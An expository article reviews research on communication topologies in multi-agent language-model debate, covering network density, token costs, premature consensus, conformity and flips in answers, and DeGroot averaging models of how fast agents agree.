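# Communication topology and premature consensus in multi-agent language-model systems

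## How language-model agents are connected

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. A language-model agent is such a model together with a prompt that gives it a task, and often with a role, a memory or access to tools. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on a problem and exchange messages. The system's communication topology is the pattern of which agents read which others' messages. Designers usually evaluate a topology for cost and accuracy, but it also affects how soon the agents agree and how far one agent's mistake or strange opinion can spread.

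*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 141 studies, the oldest from 2023, and found that 72.2% of the designs in them let every agent read every other. According to the review, researchers had adopted this pattern by convention and had seldom compared it with anything else. Most experiments connect between three and sixteen agents, though real populations can be far larger. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026).

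### Nodes, links and rounds

In network theory terms, each agent is a node and each channel between two agents is a link. A message is the text that passes along a link, usually an agent's whole answer with its reasoning. In each round of a debate, every agent writes one answer.

An agent's degree is the number of other agents it is linked to. Where links run in one direction, its in-degree is the number of agents it reads. A hub is an agent with many more links than most. In one of the networks that Passaro and colleagues built, half of the 10,000 agents had four or five links, while the best-connected 2.5% had 36 to 100.

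Density compares the links a network has with the links it could have. Among n agents there is room for n(n − 1)/2 two-way links, so a network with E links has the density

D = 2E / (n(n − 1)).

Six agents can have at most 15 links. If all 15 exist, the network is fully connected and its density D is 1. Six agents in a ring have 6 links, so D is 0.4. When all agents have the same degree k, the formula simplifies to k/(n − 1). In a ring, k is 2, so density falls as agents are added and is about 0.02 with a hundred agents.

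Path length is the number of links on the shortest route between two agents. A message crosses one link per round, so the path length is also the minimum number of rounds of revision before either agent can affect the other's answer. Two agents three links apart need at least three rounds.

### A debate, step by step

Most of these experiments are based on a procedure from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). The agents are copies of one model, and none is assigned a side to defend. One example is a school problem about counting the gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies.

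In the first round each agent answers alone. One agent set up the wrong equation, tried a few values and arrived at 225. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds and gave the correct answer, 595. The software then copied each agent's answer into the other's next prompt and asked for an updated response. In the second round the first agent corrected the rubies but got the emeralds wrong and answered 560, while the second stayed at 595. After one more exchange the first agent also answered 595, but it wrote that it agreed with the other agent instead of redoing the sum. If the second agent had been wrong, the same step would have spread the error.

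Li, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Multi-Agent Debate with Sparse Communication Topology*, set the general procedure out in three steps:

1. Every agent answers the question independently. The software normally samples the answers with some randomness, so that copies of one model do not all write the same thing.
2. From round 2 on, each agent reads the previous round's answers from the agents it has links to, and revises its own. All agents do this at the same time, and the step can repeat for several rounds.
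3. If the agents still differ at the end, a majority vote picks the answer.

Only the second step involves the topology. Du and colleagues mostly used three agents and two rounds. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) still uses three agents, each of which receives the question, its own previous answer and the other two agents' answers.

Letting agents read each other's answers, as in debate, can improve accuracy. On arithmetic problems, Du and colleagues measured 67.0% accuracy for a single agent, 69.0% for a vote among agents that never read each other's answers, and 81.8% for debate. On grade-school word problems, they measured 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%, though the error margins of the vote and the debate overlap. These results are for a 2023 model on a hundred problems per task. *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites later analyses which found that debate among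 copies of one model does not necessarily beat a plain vote over their first answers.

Agents speak in turn in 42.4% of the designs that Motger and colleagues surveyed and write simultaneously in 47.0%. When agents speak in turn, the first can anchor the rest. Many systems also leave the final decision to a single judge.

### The common shapes

In a fully connected network, every agent can read every other. In a ring, each agent reads only its two neighbours. In a star, one agent is the hub and every other agent is linked only to it. In a chain, the agents are linked in a line, and in a tree, they branch from a single root. The table gives the figures for six agents with two-way links. Its tree has a root with two branches, one of which splits again.

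| Shape | Links | Density | Highest degree | Average path length | Peer answers read per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 15 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 30 |
| Ring | 6 | 0.40 | 2 | 1.80 | 12 |
| Star | 5 | 0.33 | 5 | 1.67 | 10 |
| Tree | 5 | 0.33 | 3 | 2.13 | 10 |
| Chain | 5 | 0.33 | 2 | 2.33 | 10 |

The star, the tree and the chain have the same density but very different path lengths, so density alone is a poor predictor of how a network will behave. The star spreads information quickly because everything goes through the hub, but this also makes it dependent on the hub. Li and colleagues placed one stronger model among five weaker ones in a star. Its answer reached all the others in one round of debate when it was at the centre, and in two when it was on the rim.

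Networks with the same degree and density can still differ in structure. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) used eight networks of 16 agents, each agent with three links, giving every network a density of 0.2. Four of the networks have short paths. The other four have longer paths, a more centralised layout or more clustering, meaning that an agent's neighbours are more likely to be linked to one another.

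A small-world network combines local links with a few long shortcuts. The shortcuts matter more as the group grows. In a ring of a hundred agents, the average path is about 25 links, and a few random connections across the circle shorten it sharply. Wang and colleagues tested a design inspired by this idea with eight agents. Each agent reads one fixed neighbour and one distant agent that the software picks again every round. They compared this design with a ring and with a rule that draws both peers at random. An agent reads two of its seven peers in all three designs, so only the choice of peers differs.

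A layered network arranges agents in stages, and each stage reads only the output of earlier ones. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Communication through Attention Steering with Context Relevance* (2026) compares this structure to a multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network in which signals also pass through the layers in one direction.

Papers do not always use the names of these shapes in the same way. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), an agent in a chain sees only the answer of the agent immediately before it. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026), an agent in a chain sees all earlier answers. With six agents, the agents read a total of 5 answers in the first design and 15 in the second. The second design links every pair of agents, as a fully connected network does, but only in one direction. The decision rule can also change with the shape. *Corrupting Ties* uses a majority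 vote for its fully connected network and a designated final agent for its star, chain and cycle, so a difference in outcome between its star and its fully connected network could come from the shape or the decision rule.

### Changing links and one-way links

A network is fixed if its links stay the same in every round. Motger and colleagues classed 88.7% of the designs as fixed and 9.9% as changing. A changing design might drop agents that perform poorly or, like the random rule of Wang and colleagues, draw new peers every round.

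Links also differ in direction. In a debate they usually run both ways, so if one agent reads another's output, the other reads the first agent's output a round later. In a pipeline, or chain, they run one way, and an early agent never receives later agents' responses to its work. *ST-EVO* (2026) gives MetaGPT and ChatDev, which divide software development among agents with different jobs, as examples of chains.

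*Cut the Crap* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) explains that the constraints on a link's direction depend on whether it runs within a round or between rounds. Links within a round cannot form a loop, because an agent cannot read an answer that does not exist yet. Links between rounds can connect any agent to any other, because they always run from an earlier answer to a later one.

Any debate can be redrawn with only one-way links. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this by using a separate node for each agent at each time step, so each node represents a single call to the model. Six agents over three rounds become 18 nodes in three layers. There are 30 arrows from each layer to the next if the agents are fully connected, or 12 if they form a ring. If each agent's prompt also includes its own previous answer,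 there are six more.

The redrawn graph shows which of the original answers a revised answer can depend on. In the six-agent ring, an agent's answer after one revision can depend on three of them, its own and those of its two neighbours. After two revisions it can depend on five, and after three on all six. When the agents are fully connected, it can depend on all six after one revision. A debate is thus a layered network in which the same agents appear in every layer. As a design choice, "layered" normally has the narrower meaning that each stage brings in new agents and no agent revises its answer.

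### What the reading costs

Providers charge by the token, a unit of text about the length of a short word, for both what a model reads and what it writes. If each of n agents reads answers from k peers, the group reads nk answers per round. Six fully connected agents read 6 × 5 = 30 answers. In a ring, they read 6 × 2 = 12, or 60% fewer.

The number of tokens falls by less than that. Each agent still has to read the question and the instructions, which Li and colleagues repeat in every debate prompt, and in many designs its own last answer too. Call the length of this fixed part F and the length of one peer answer A. An agent then reads F + 5A tokens per round when fully connected and F + 2A in a ring, and the saving is

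3A / (F + 5A).

The saving would reach 60% only if F, the fixed part, were zero. It is 50% if the fixed part is as long as one answer, and about 43% if it is twice as long. The overall saving is lower still because agents don't read each other's answers in the first round, so that round uses the same number of input tokens in both networks. Li and colleagues measured savings of between a third and just over half in the ring, counting only input tokens. The agents write the same number of answers in both networks.

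Other design choices also affect how much each agent reads. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the agents keep their dialogue history, so their input grows with every round. When Du and colleagues ran larger groups, they had a model condense the peers' answers into one summary, which reduces the reading without removing any links between agents.

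### Reading all neighbours or meeting one

Degree has a second meaning in experiments that use the naming game. In this game, two agents meet, each proposes a name without seeing the other's choice, and both score if the names match. A shared convention can emerge over many meetings. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's version, agents choose among ten letters, gaining 100 points for a match and losing 50 for a mismatch. The software picks one link at random, the two agents on it play, and each adds the result to a memory of its last 2, 5 or 10 meetings.

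An agent in this game meets one peer at a time, whatever its degree. Passaro and colleagues give the arithmetic for populations in which the software picks links at random. After t rounds, an agent with k links has had on average

2kt / ⟨k⟩

meetings, where ⟨k⟩ is the average degree in the network. If all agents have the same degree, k and ⟨k⟩ cancel, and everyone averages two meetings per round whether the network gives them 4 links or 256. More links mean more varied partners and no extra meetings. Where degrees are unequal, hubs meet others more often. In the network with the well-connected 2.5%, those agents averaged about 55 links against 4.4 for the least connected half, and so met others 12.6 times as often.

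In a debate, by contrast, an agent that goes from two neighbours to five has five answers in front of it at once and can see which of them is in the majority. A finding that sparse networks slow agreement may therefore have one cause in debates and another in naming games. The word "round" does not carry over either. It means one revision by every agent in a debate, a single meeting in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment, and as many meetings as there are agents in that of Passaro and colleagues. (Those agents are also not live models: to simulate up to 100,000 of them, the researchers used tables of choice probabilities extracted from four models.)

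Links between agents can also carry value deviations. An agent's values deviate when the values it expresses differ from those of the other agents or from those its designers intended. The deviation is one-off if the agent starts with the deviant position and later revises it, while a committed agent never changes its position, whatever it reads. Passaro and colleagues test committed agents that always put forward the same word. Values in the ordinary sense have had less attention. The nearest substitute is experiments that inject a bias into a network, as *Corrupting Ties* does with five agents.

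## What premature consensus is and how it is measured

Most debates aim at agreement, and many systems stop as soon as the agents agree. Consensus is premature if the agents reach it before they have used or checked the information available to them, so that they can no longer correct a wrong answer. This information may be a retrieved document, the output of a test, or the reasoning of a single agent that got a different result.

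This definition does not depend on how fast agents agree. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses the term more narrowly, for agents that converge fast on a confident but wrong answer, and lists slow drift to a wrong answer as a separate failure. Under the broader definition, slow drift is also premature if the agents passed over evidence. Fast agreement is often a good sign. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that agents were right 82.1% of the time when they all agreed in the first round, compared with 46.4% for longer debates, presumably because easy questions cause little dispute.

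Conformity, an agent's move toward the majority's answer, also differs from premature consensus because it can spread a correction as well as an error. Agents can agree by coincidence in one round and split again in the next, so they can still correct themselves. They can also give the same answer for contradictory reasons, which counts as premature consensus if nobody examined the contradiction and the answer is now fixed.

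### Three small cases

Suppose five agents all read one another. On an easy question, all five give the right answer in round 1. In a debate with a lone dissenter, four agents give the same wrong answer and the fifth gives the right answer but abandons it in round 2. In a debate with a shared error, all five make the same mistake in round 1.

| | Easy question | Lone dissenter | Shared error |
|---|---|---|---|
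| First answers | 5 right | 1 right, 4 wrong | 5 wrong |
| Final answers | 5 right | 5 wrong | 5 wrong |
| Rounds to consensus | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Answer entropy in round 1 (bits) | 0 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Majority share in round 1 | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Flips from right to wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Flips from wrong to right | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The easy question is not a case of premature consensus. Each agent worked the answer out alone, and another round would only cost tokens.

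The debate with the lone dissenter is an example of premature consensus if the dissenter gave way because it was outnumbered, or if the other four agents never examined its reasoning. Its switch doesn't change the group's answer, because a majority vote in round 1 would have returned the same wrong one. But the switch removes the only correct answer that a later round, a judge or a human reviewer could have picked up. If the other agents had examined the dissenter's reasoning and still rejected it, the failure would have been bad judgment rather than premature consensus.

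In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed GPT-4o agents the answers of four peers and controlled how many of those answers were correct. The agents' accuracy rose with the number of correct peers, from 5.6% with none to 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

In the shared-error case, the agents agreed before they had read anything from one another, so no link caused the agreement and no other topology would have prevented it. The agreement is premature if the system stopped without running an available search or test that would have exposed the mistake. If no available evidence contradicted the answer, the agents are wrong, but their agreement is not premature.

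Real debates often mix a shared error with pressure from peers. According to *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026), individual bias and conformity together push a group into a biased consensus when there is little randomness in the agents' answers, and mixing different agents makes this less likely. Even on disputed questions, an agent that is wrong may have no peer with the right answer. In Hao and colleagues' study, this was true of 49.2% of the agents that began with a wrong answer and kept it on a second look.

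### Counting agreement

In the table, every row below the answers has the same value for the easy question and the shared error, so a researcher who does not know the right answer cannot use these measures to tell the two cases apart.

Time to consensus, the number of rounds until all agents give the same answer, also depends heavily on the questions. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models converged after an average of 2.0 rounds on grade-school arithmetic and 4.1 rounds on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. A comparison of two networks therefore needs to use the same questions for both. It also needs a rule for debates that never converge, because leaving them out of the average probably excludes the hardest questions.

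Majority share is the fraction of agents that hold the most common answer. Answer entropy measures how spread out the answers are:

H = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ

Here pₐ is the share of agents that give answer a. H is 0 when all agents agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. If three of five agents agree, the majority share is 60% whatever the other two answer. The entropy is 0.97 bits if those two agree with each other and 1.37 bits if they do not, because it also depends on how many different answers remain. Both measures describe a single round and do not show how the agents reached their answers.

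With an answer key, researchers can measure whether a consensus is correct as well as how often agents reach one. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* defines a consensus rate, the share of initially disputed questions that end in unanimity, and a consensus correctness rate, the share of those unanimous answers that are right. In the experiment, prompts specified how much agents should like, trust or follow one another. In some conditions, agents given positive relations reached consensus more often than agents given no such instruction, but their consensus was less often correct. Because both rates include only initially disputed questions, they miss cases where all the agents start with the same wrong answer.

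Wrong agreement is still common with more recent models. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran four-round debates among Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B and found that 23.9% of initially disputed questions ended in unanimous agreement on a wrong answer. That figure is an upper bound on premature consensus, since it includes errors that the agents could not have discovered. The agents also gave a probability for every option, and these often showed doubt despite the unanimous vote. In 81.9% of all cases of wrong consensus, either no option or more than one had a pooled probability above a threshold calibrated on other questions. Simpler thresholds on the same probabilities caught a comparable share.

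All of these measures use only the agents' answers, so they miss conflicts in the reasoning. In a medical example from *The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026), three agents correctly recommend atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat, but they explain the drug by three mutually incompatible mechanisms. To look for such cases, Wang and Yang split each agent's reasoning into steps and compared the steps of agents that gave the same answer. On 499 medical questions, one round of debate cut the rate of detected contradictions from 0.144 to 0.054, but the similarity of the reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769.

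The drop in contradictions is the weaker of the two results. On 14.2% of the questions, no two of the three agents agreed after debate, and the measure excludes those questions. If each of those counts as a full contradiction, the debating agents contradict each other more than agents that never communicated.

### Agreement that lasts

Coincidental agreement is easier to filter out, because it tends not to survive another round. Ruan and colleagues call agreement stable when at least α agents give the same answer for β rounds in a row. In their example, there are three agents, and α and β are both 2. The agents first answer 17, 17 and 13, so a majority vote would return 17. After reading each other's reasoning, one agent finds its mistake and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. Because the majority has changed, the count restarts, and the system accepts 13 only if at least two agents give it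 again in the next round.

On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy was 85% when the system accepted the first majority it saw (β = 1) and about 98% when it waited for one confirming round (β = 2). Waiting longer took more time without improving accuracy. Requiring more models to agree (a stricter α) did not help either. With five models on olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree.

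Ruan and colleagues then compared this rule with debates that run to a fixed limit and wait for every agent in every round. Their system was 1.2 to 20 times faster and wrote 1.1 to 4.4 times fewer tokens. Accuracy stayed within 2.5 points, with the largest gap on the olympiad problems, 47% against 49.5%. Much of the speedup comes from cancelling slow agents once enough of the others agree, which is separate from the stability test.

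The protocol also comes with a proof that its answers never get worse from round to round. The proof assumes that an agent that reads several solutions always writes one at least as good as the best of them. To check this, Ruan and colleagues let a weak model, Llama 3.1 8B, exchange solutions with DeepSeek-R1. Llama improved from 43% to 79% on a general knowledge test, and DeepSeek-R1 barely changed. But on the AIME problems, DeepSeek-R1 initially got 70% right, and Llama reached only 54.4% after reading its solutions. Llama therefore read a correct solution and still answered wrongly on at least 15% of the problems.

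Stability is not evidence of correctness in the other two cases either, because the five agents with the shared error and the four that outnumber the lone dissenter would pass the test at any β.

### Right answers abandoned

A more direct sign of premature consensus is an agent giving up a correct answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) built ten teams of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared a majority vote on the agents' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On common-sense questions, accuracy fell in all ten teams, by 0.8 to 8.0 percentage points. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it fell in seven teams, and the worst affected, one Llama with two Mistrals, dropped from 40.0% to 28.0%. On grade-school arithmetic, accuracy rose in six teams. Many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error.

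Among agents that changed their answer, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it. Wynn and colleagues also told the agents to maximise a payoff for correct answers, but this did not reduce changes from right to wrong.

These are small models from 2024 or earlier, and the count is also weak because agents change their answers even when nobody contradicts them. Hao and colleagues measured this with five GPT-4o agents on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On each disputed question, every agent answered a second time under three separate conditions: alone, after seeing its peers' answers, and after seeing their answers and reasoning. Agents that reconsidered alone changed their answers in 37% of 5,200 cases.

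That left 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when alone. In 960 of these (29.3%), it switched to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. Of these switches, 295 went from right to wrong, 349 from wrong to right and 316 from one wrong answer to another.

Opportunity also matters, because an agent can adopt a right answer only if a peer holds one. Hao and colleagues restricted the comparison to agents with that opportunity and adjusted for how many peers backed the agent's first answer. When agents could read the full reasoning, they gave up a right answer in 32.1% of cases and adopted a right one in 40.4%. Wynn and colleagues, using different models and questions, found the reverse. Hao and colleagues' result is clear only for GPT-4o on this benchmark. With other models and benchmarks, the difference is mostly in the same direction but too uncertain to rely on.

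Better individual answers did not produce a better group answer. The majority vote was right on 76.22% of all questions at the start, 77.35% after the agents reconsidered alone, and the same share after they read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, the exchange corrected the majority answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on 107 others, and used 57% more tokens.

In the debates that Pitre and colleagues ran on six datasets, most groups that failed had started with a wrong majority and did not recover. A wrong initial majority stayed wrong in 40.6% of cases, while a correct one ended with a wrong answer in 3.6%. A correct minority failed to change the outcome in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. With seven agents instead of three, these failures rose from 11.4% to 17.7% and the successes fell from 7.9% to 2.5%.

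### A taxonomy of failed debates

Pitre and colleagues also tried to label premature consensus directly, from transcripts. They ran 7,300 tasks from eight datasets covering finance, medicine, ethics, general knowledge, programming and questions that require several documents. Most groups had three, five or seven agents, drawn from open-weight models ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to gpt-oss-120B. The question-answering debates ran for up to five rounds, and the agents also saw each other's confidence scores. If the agents still disagreed at the end, a moderator chose the answer. Some groups had tools, assigned roles or a supervisor.

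Of these runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and the taxonomy rests on the 3,211 of them that lasted more than one round. Debates that stopped after a unanimous mistake in round 1 are therefore missing. Premature consensus, which the taxonomy defines as converging too early or following a majority without independent verification, appears in 1,913 traces, or 59.6%. It takes four forms:

| Form | Traces | Share of the 1,913 |
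|---|---|---|
| Convergence without verification: agents agree because others agree | 1,053 | 55% |
| Lock-in to an early answer that later rounds fail to escape | 571 | 30% |
| Closure on uncertain or incomplete evidence | 367 | 19% |
| Masked conflict: agreement covers an unresolved disagreement | 153 | 8% |

The rows add up to more than 1,913 because one trace can have several labels.

Language models did most of the labelling. GPT-5.4-nano summarised each failed trace, proposed three to eight tags with supporting evidence, and sorted the tags into broad categories. GPT-4.1-mini then divided the largest groups of tags further. Its instructions ruled out "other" and "unknown", so some traces may have been given a detailed label that fits them poorly. To check the labels, three people each annotated 200 of the failed traces. Across all the detailed labels together, the automatic labels matched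 the human ones with an F1 score of 0.84, where 1 would mean no missed or false labels.

The link between premature consensus and wrong answers is less clear. Pitre and colleagues found premature consensus in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones, but the prompt for labelling the failed debates presupposed a failure, while the model that labelled the successful ones was not told the outcome. In a separate set of 304 debates, each right debate was paired with a wrong one on the same question, and the labelling model was never told the outcome. It labelled 134 of these debates as premature consensus, split almost evenly between right and wrong. Part of the original gap may therefore come from the prompts or from the difficulty of the questions. The label is also somewhat noisy. Two labelling runs with nearly the same definition agreed on 81.2% of the debates, a kappa of 0.62, where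 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Pitre and colleagues used the same 304 debates to test the simpler measures. They trained a model to predict premature consensus one round ahead from entropy, majority share, flips and stated confidence, without the message text. The model gave a timely warning in 69% of the debates that reached premature consensus, and 60% of its warnings were correct. These measures therefore carry some information about premature consensus, but they are a poor substitute for reading the transcript.

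The frequency of premature consensus did not change detectably with team size, assigned roles or the presence of a supervisor. On two datasets whose questions require several documents, access to evidence through retrieval made premature consensus rarer and cut the overall failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. The study did not test whether sparse networks do better than fully connected ones.

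## How the network sets the speed of agreement

A communication topology determines which answers each agent reads. Predicting how fast a group will agree also requires a rule for how agents use those answers. The simplest rule is averaging, in which every agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it sees. John French and Frank Harary studied this rule in the 1950s as a model of social influence, and the statistician Morris DeGroot gave it its general form in 1974. Experiments with language models support the averaging model's prediction of how fast a group agrees much better than its prediction of the opinion the group settles on.

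### The averaging model

In DeGroot's model, agent i holds an opinion xᵢ, a number between 0 and 1. It could be the agent's confidence that a claim is true, or its stance for or against a policy. In each round all agents update at once:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j's opinion. It is 0 if i does not read j, and each agent's weights, including the one on its own opinion, add up to 1. If W is the table of all these weights, with one row per reader, the rule for the whole group is

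x(t+1) = W x(t)

and the opinions after t rounds are x(t) = Wᵗ x(0).

Averaging makes sense only for opinions with a meaningful midpoint. In the gem problem that Du and colleagues used, the midpoint between the answers 225 and 595 is 410, which neither agent has any reason to give. The averaging model therefore suits stances and confidence levels better than answers to exam questions.

For example, six agents could form a ring in which each gives a weight of 1/3 to its own opinion and to each of its two neighbours' opinions. If three adjacent agents start at 1 and the other three at 0, the middle agent of each group keeps its opinion in the first round because both its neighbours share it. The other four agents each have one neighbour from the other group, so they move a third of the way towards that group's opinion, to 2/3 or 1/3. The standard deviation of the six opinions falls by about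 a third each round, from 0.50 to 0.32, then to 0.21 and 0.14.

### Why one eigenvalue sets the pace

The factor of two thirds comes from W. An eigenvector of W is a pattern of opinions that a round of averaging rescales without changing its shape, and the matching eigenvalue λ is the scaling factor. If the starting opinions are a sum of such patterns, v₁ to vₙ, then the opinions after t rounds are

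x(t) = c₁v₁ + c₂λ₂ᵗv₂ + … + cₙλₙᵗvₙ

where the numbers c₁ to cₙ measure how much of each pattern the starting opinions contain. In the first pattern, v₁, all agents hold the same opinion. Averaging leaves it unchanged, so λ₁ is 1. All the other terms are disagreement. If the group reaches consensus from any start, their eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in size and the terms die out.

The term with the largest remaining eigenvalue dies out last, so after a few rounds the disagreement shrinks by roughly that factor each time. This factor is the second-largest eigenvalue modulus, |λ₂|, where "modulus" means the size of a number without its sign. Setting |λ₂|ᵗ equal to 1/2 gives the number of rounds in which disagreement halves:

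t½ = ln 2 / (−ln |λ₂|)

The halving time is 3.1 rounds for an eigenvalue of 0.8, 6.6 for 0.9 and 13.5 for 0.95. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) points out that the usual proof assumes any set of opinions can be written as a combination of W's eigenvectors. This assumption holds whenever links run both ways and each agent gives equal weight to every opinion it reads and to its own.

Because eigenvalues can be negative, *Social networks, confirmation bias and shock elections* (2020) defines the modulus as the larger of |λ₂| and |λₙ|, the absolute values of the second-highest and lowest eigenvalues. Suppose the agents in the ring of six start alternately at 1 and 0. An agent at 1 then reads two zeros and moves to 1/3, while its neighbours move to 2/3. The agents have swapped sides, and the gap between neighbours is a third of what it was. The eigenvalue of this pattern is −1/3, so it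 fades faster than the pattern with three agents on each side. The slowest pattern sets the rate only if the starting opinions contain some of it.

If the agents gave no weight to their own opinions, the alternating pattern would have an eigenvalue of −1 and they would swap sides forever. According to *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), a network in which every agent can influence every other, directly or indirectly, reaches consensus only if it is aperiodic, which rules out such cycles. The network is aperiodic if at least one agent gives some weight to its own opinion.

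### Rings, stars and chains

For a ring of n agents with equal weights on themselves and their two neighbours, the eigenvalues are

λ = (1 + 2 cos(2πj/n)) / 3, for j = 0, 1, …, n − 1.

The case j = 0 is full agreement, and j = 1 is the disagreement that fades most slowly, a single wave around the ring with one side above the average and the other below it. Its eigenvalue rises from 2/3 with six agents to about 0.91 with twelve, because an opinion must pass through more agents to cross the ring. In a large ring, the halving time grows with the square of the number of agents, reaching over 500 rounds with a hundred agents.

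The same calculation works for other shapes. Every network in the table has two-way links and equal weights. The table's last column gives the weight of the most influential agent's starting opinion in the final consensus.

| Network | Links | Second-largest eigenvalue modulus | Rounds to halve disagreement | Largest share in the final opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 6 agents | 15 | 0 | full agreement in 1 | 17% |
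| Star, 6 agents | 5 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 38% |
| Ring, 6 agents | 6 | 0.67 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Chain, 6 agents | 5 | 0.89 | 5.8 | 19% |
| Ring, 12 agents | 12 | 0.91 | 7.4 | 8% |

In the fully connected network, all agents compute the same average, so they agree after one round, the fewest possible. *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks* (2024) notes that the complete network has the smallest possible second eigenvalue. The star agrees faster than the ring despite having fewer links, and the chain takes almost six times as long as the star, although both have the same number of links.

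Both rings and the fully connected network end at the plain average of the starting opinions because all their agents have the same degree. These networks differ only in how fast they get there. According to *How Homophily Affects Learning and Diffusion in Networks* (Golub and Jackson, 2008), when links are two-way and weights are equal, an agent's share in the final opinion is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. When agents also weight their own opinion, each counts as its own neighbour. The hub of the star then has a degree of 6 and the five other agents have 2 each, so the hub's share is 6/16. If the hub starts at 1 and everyone else at 0, the group ends at 0.375. In the ring, a single agent starting at 1 would bring the group to only 0.167.

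Except in the fully connected network, the agents in the table move closer together but never agree exactly, so there is no strict time to consensus. Golub and Jackson later counted the rounds until all opinions lie within a small margin of one another, from the worst possible starting opinions. Disagreement falls to 1% of its original level in about 11 rounds in the ring of six and about 49 in the ring of twelve. Debates are much shorter. A four-round debate contains three revisions, after which up to 30% of the initial disagreement would remain in the smaller ring and up to 76% in the larger.

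### More links do not always help

Golub and Jackson studied large random networks with homophily, the tendency of members to prefer links to their own kind. In their example, an agent has nine contacts in its own group and one outside. Doubling the number of links gives it eighteen and two, but it still takes only 10% of its opinion from outside, so its group reaches agreement with the rest no faster. With two groups of equal size, the eigenvalue is about 0.8 and the halving time is about three rounds in both cases.

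Above a low threshold, density had no effect on the speed of averaging in their model, while homophily slowed it substantially. Data from more than eighty high-school friendship networks fitted these predictions well. Averaging could be similarly slow in a system of agent teams that exchange many messages internally and few with other teams.

Adding links one at a time can temporarily slow convergence. In *Dynamic opinion updating with endogenous networks*, where the links change along with the opinions, convergence was slow at first, then became slower, and reached its maximum speed only when the last links completed the network.

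The speed of agreement also depends on how much weight agents give their own opinions. In a fully connected network of 20 agents, consensus takes one round if each agent gives every opinion, including its own, a weight of 1/20. If each agent instead gives its own opinion 80% of the weight and splits the rest evenly among its peers, the eigenvalue is 0.79 and disagreement halves in about 2.9 rounds. In a ring of 20 agents with the same self-weight, halving takes about 70 rounds.

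### A test with twenty agents

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) compared these predictions with the behaviour of 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed eight topics, including Bitcoin, euthanasia, veganism and remote work, for 80 rounds. An opening prompt assigned each agent a position (for, against or neutral). In every later round, each agent read its own last message and those of its neighbours, then wrote a new one. A separate model, GPT-5 nano, scored the stance of each message, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1.

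Most networks were random, with each possible one-way link existing with probability p, usually between 0.15 and 0.35. An agent therefore read the opinions of about three to seven of the other 19. A small share of runs used a ring or a fully connected network. In the prompts, "self-confident" agents were told that their own previous opinion counted for 0.80 and the others' opinions for 0.20. For "open-minded" agents, the figures were 0.60 and 0.40.

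The agents usually converged. In 50 discussions of Bitcoin, the average standard deviation of the opinions fell from around 0.4 to around 0.1, and an exponential curve fitted the decline closely (R² = 0.965). Networks with a higher p converged faster and ended with less disagreement. Yazici and colleagues ran 113 more discussions, varying the confident agents' self-weight from 65% to 90% to get a wider range of eigenvalues. The measured halving times rose with |λ₂| and followed the theoretical formula closely.

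This is good evidence for the formula, but the design favours it. The prompts stated the weights that make up W, so the agents may have been following an explicit instruction to average. Varying the self-weight also changed the eigenvalue without changing who read whom. Ordinary debate prompts contain no such numbers, and when the researchers removed them in another 108 runs, the average final standard deviation was 0.165 instead of 0.083. Disagreement in the Bitcoin runs levelled off at about a quarter of its starting value, so they show only about two halvings.

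The theory was much worse at predicting the agents' final opinions. Given the starting opinions and the network, the averaging model predicted the final scores with a root mean squared error of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers sorted the outcomes into for, neutral and against, the model picked the right category 32% of the time, no better than guessing.

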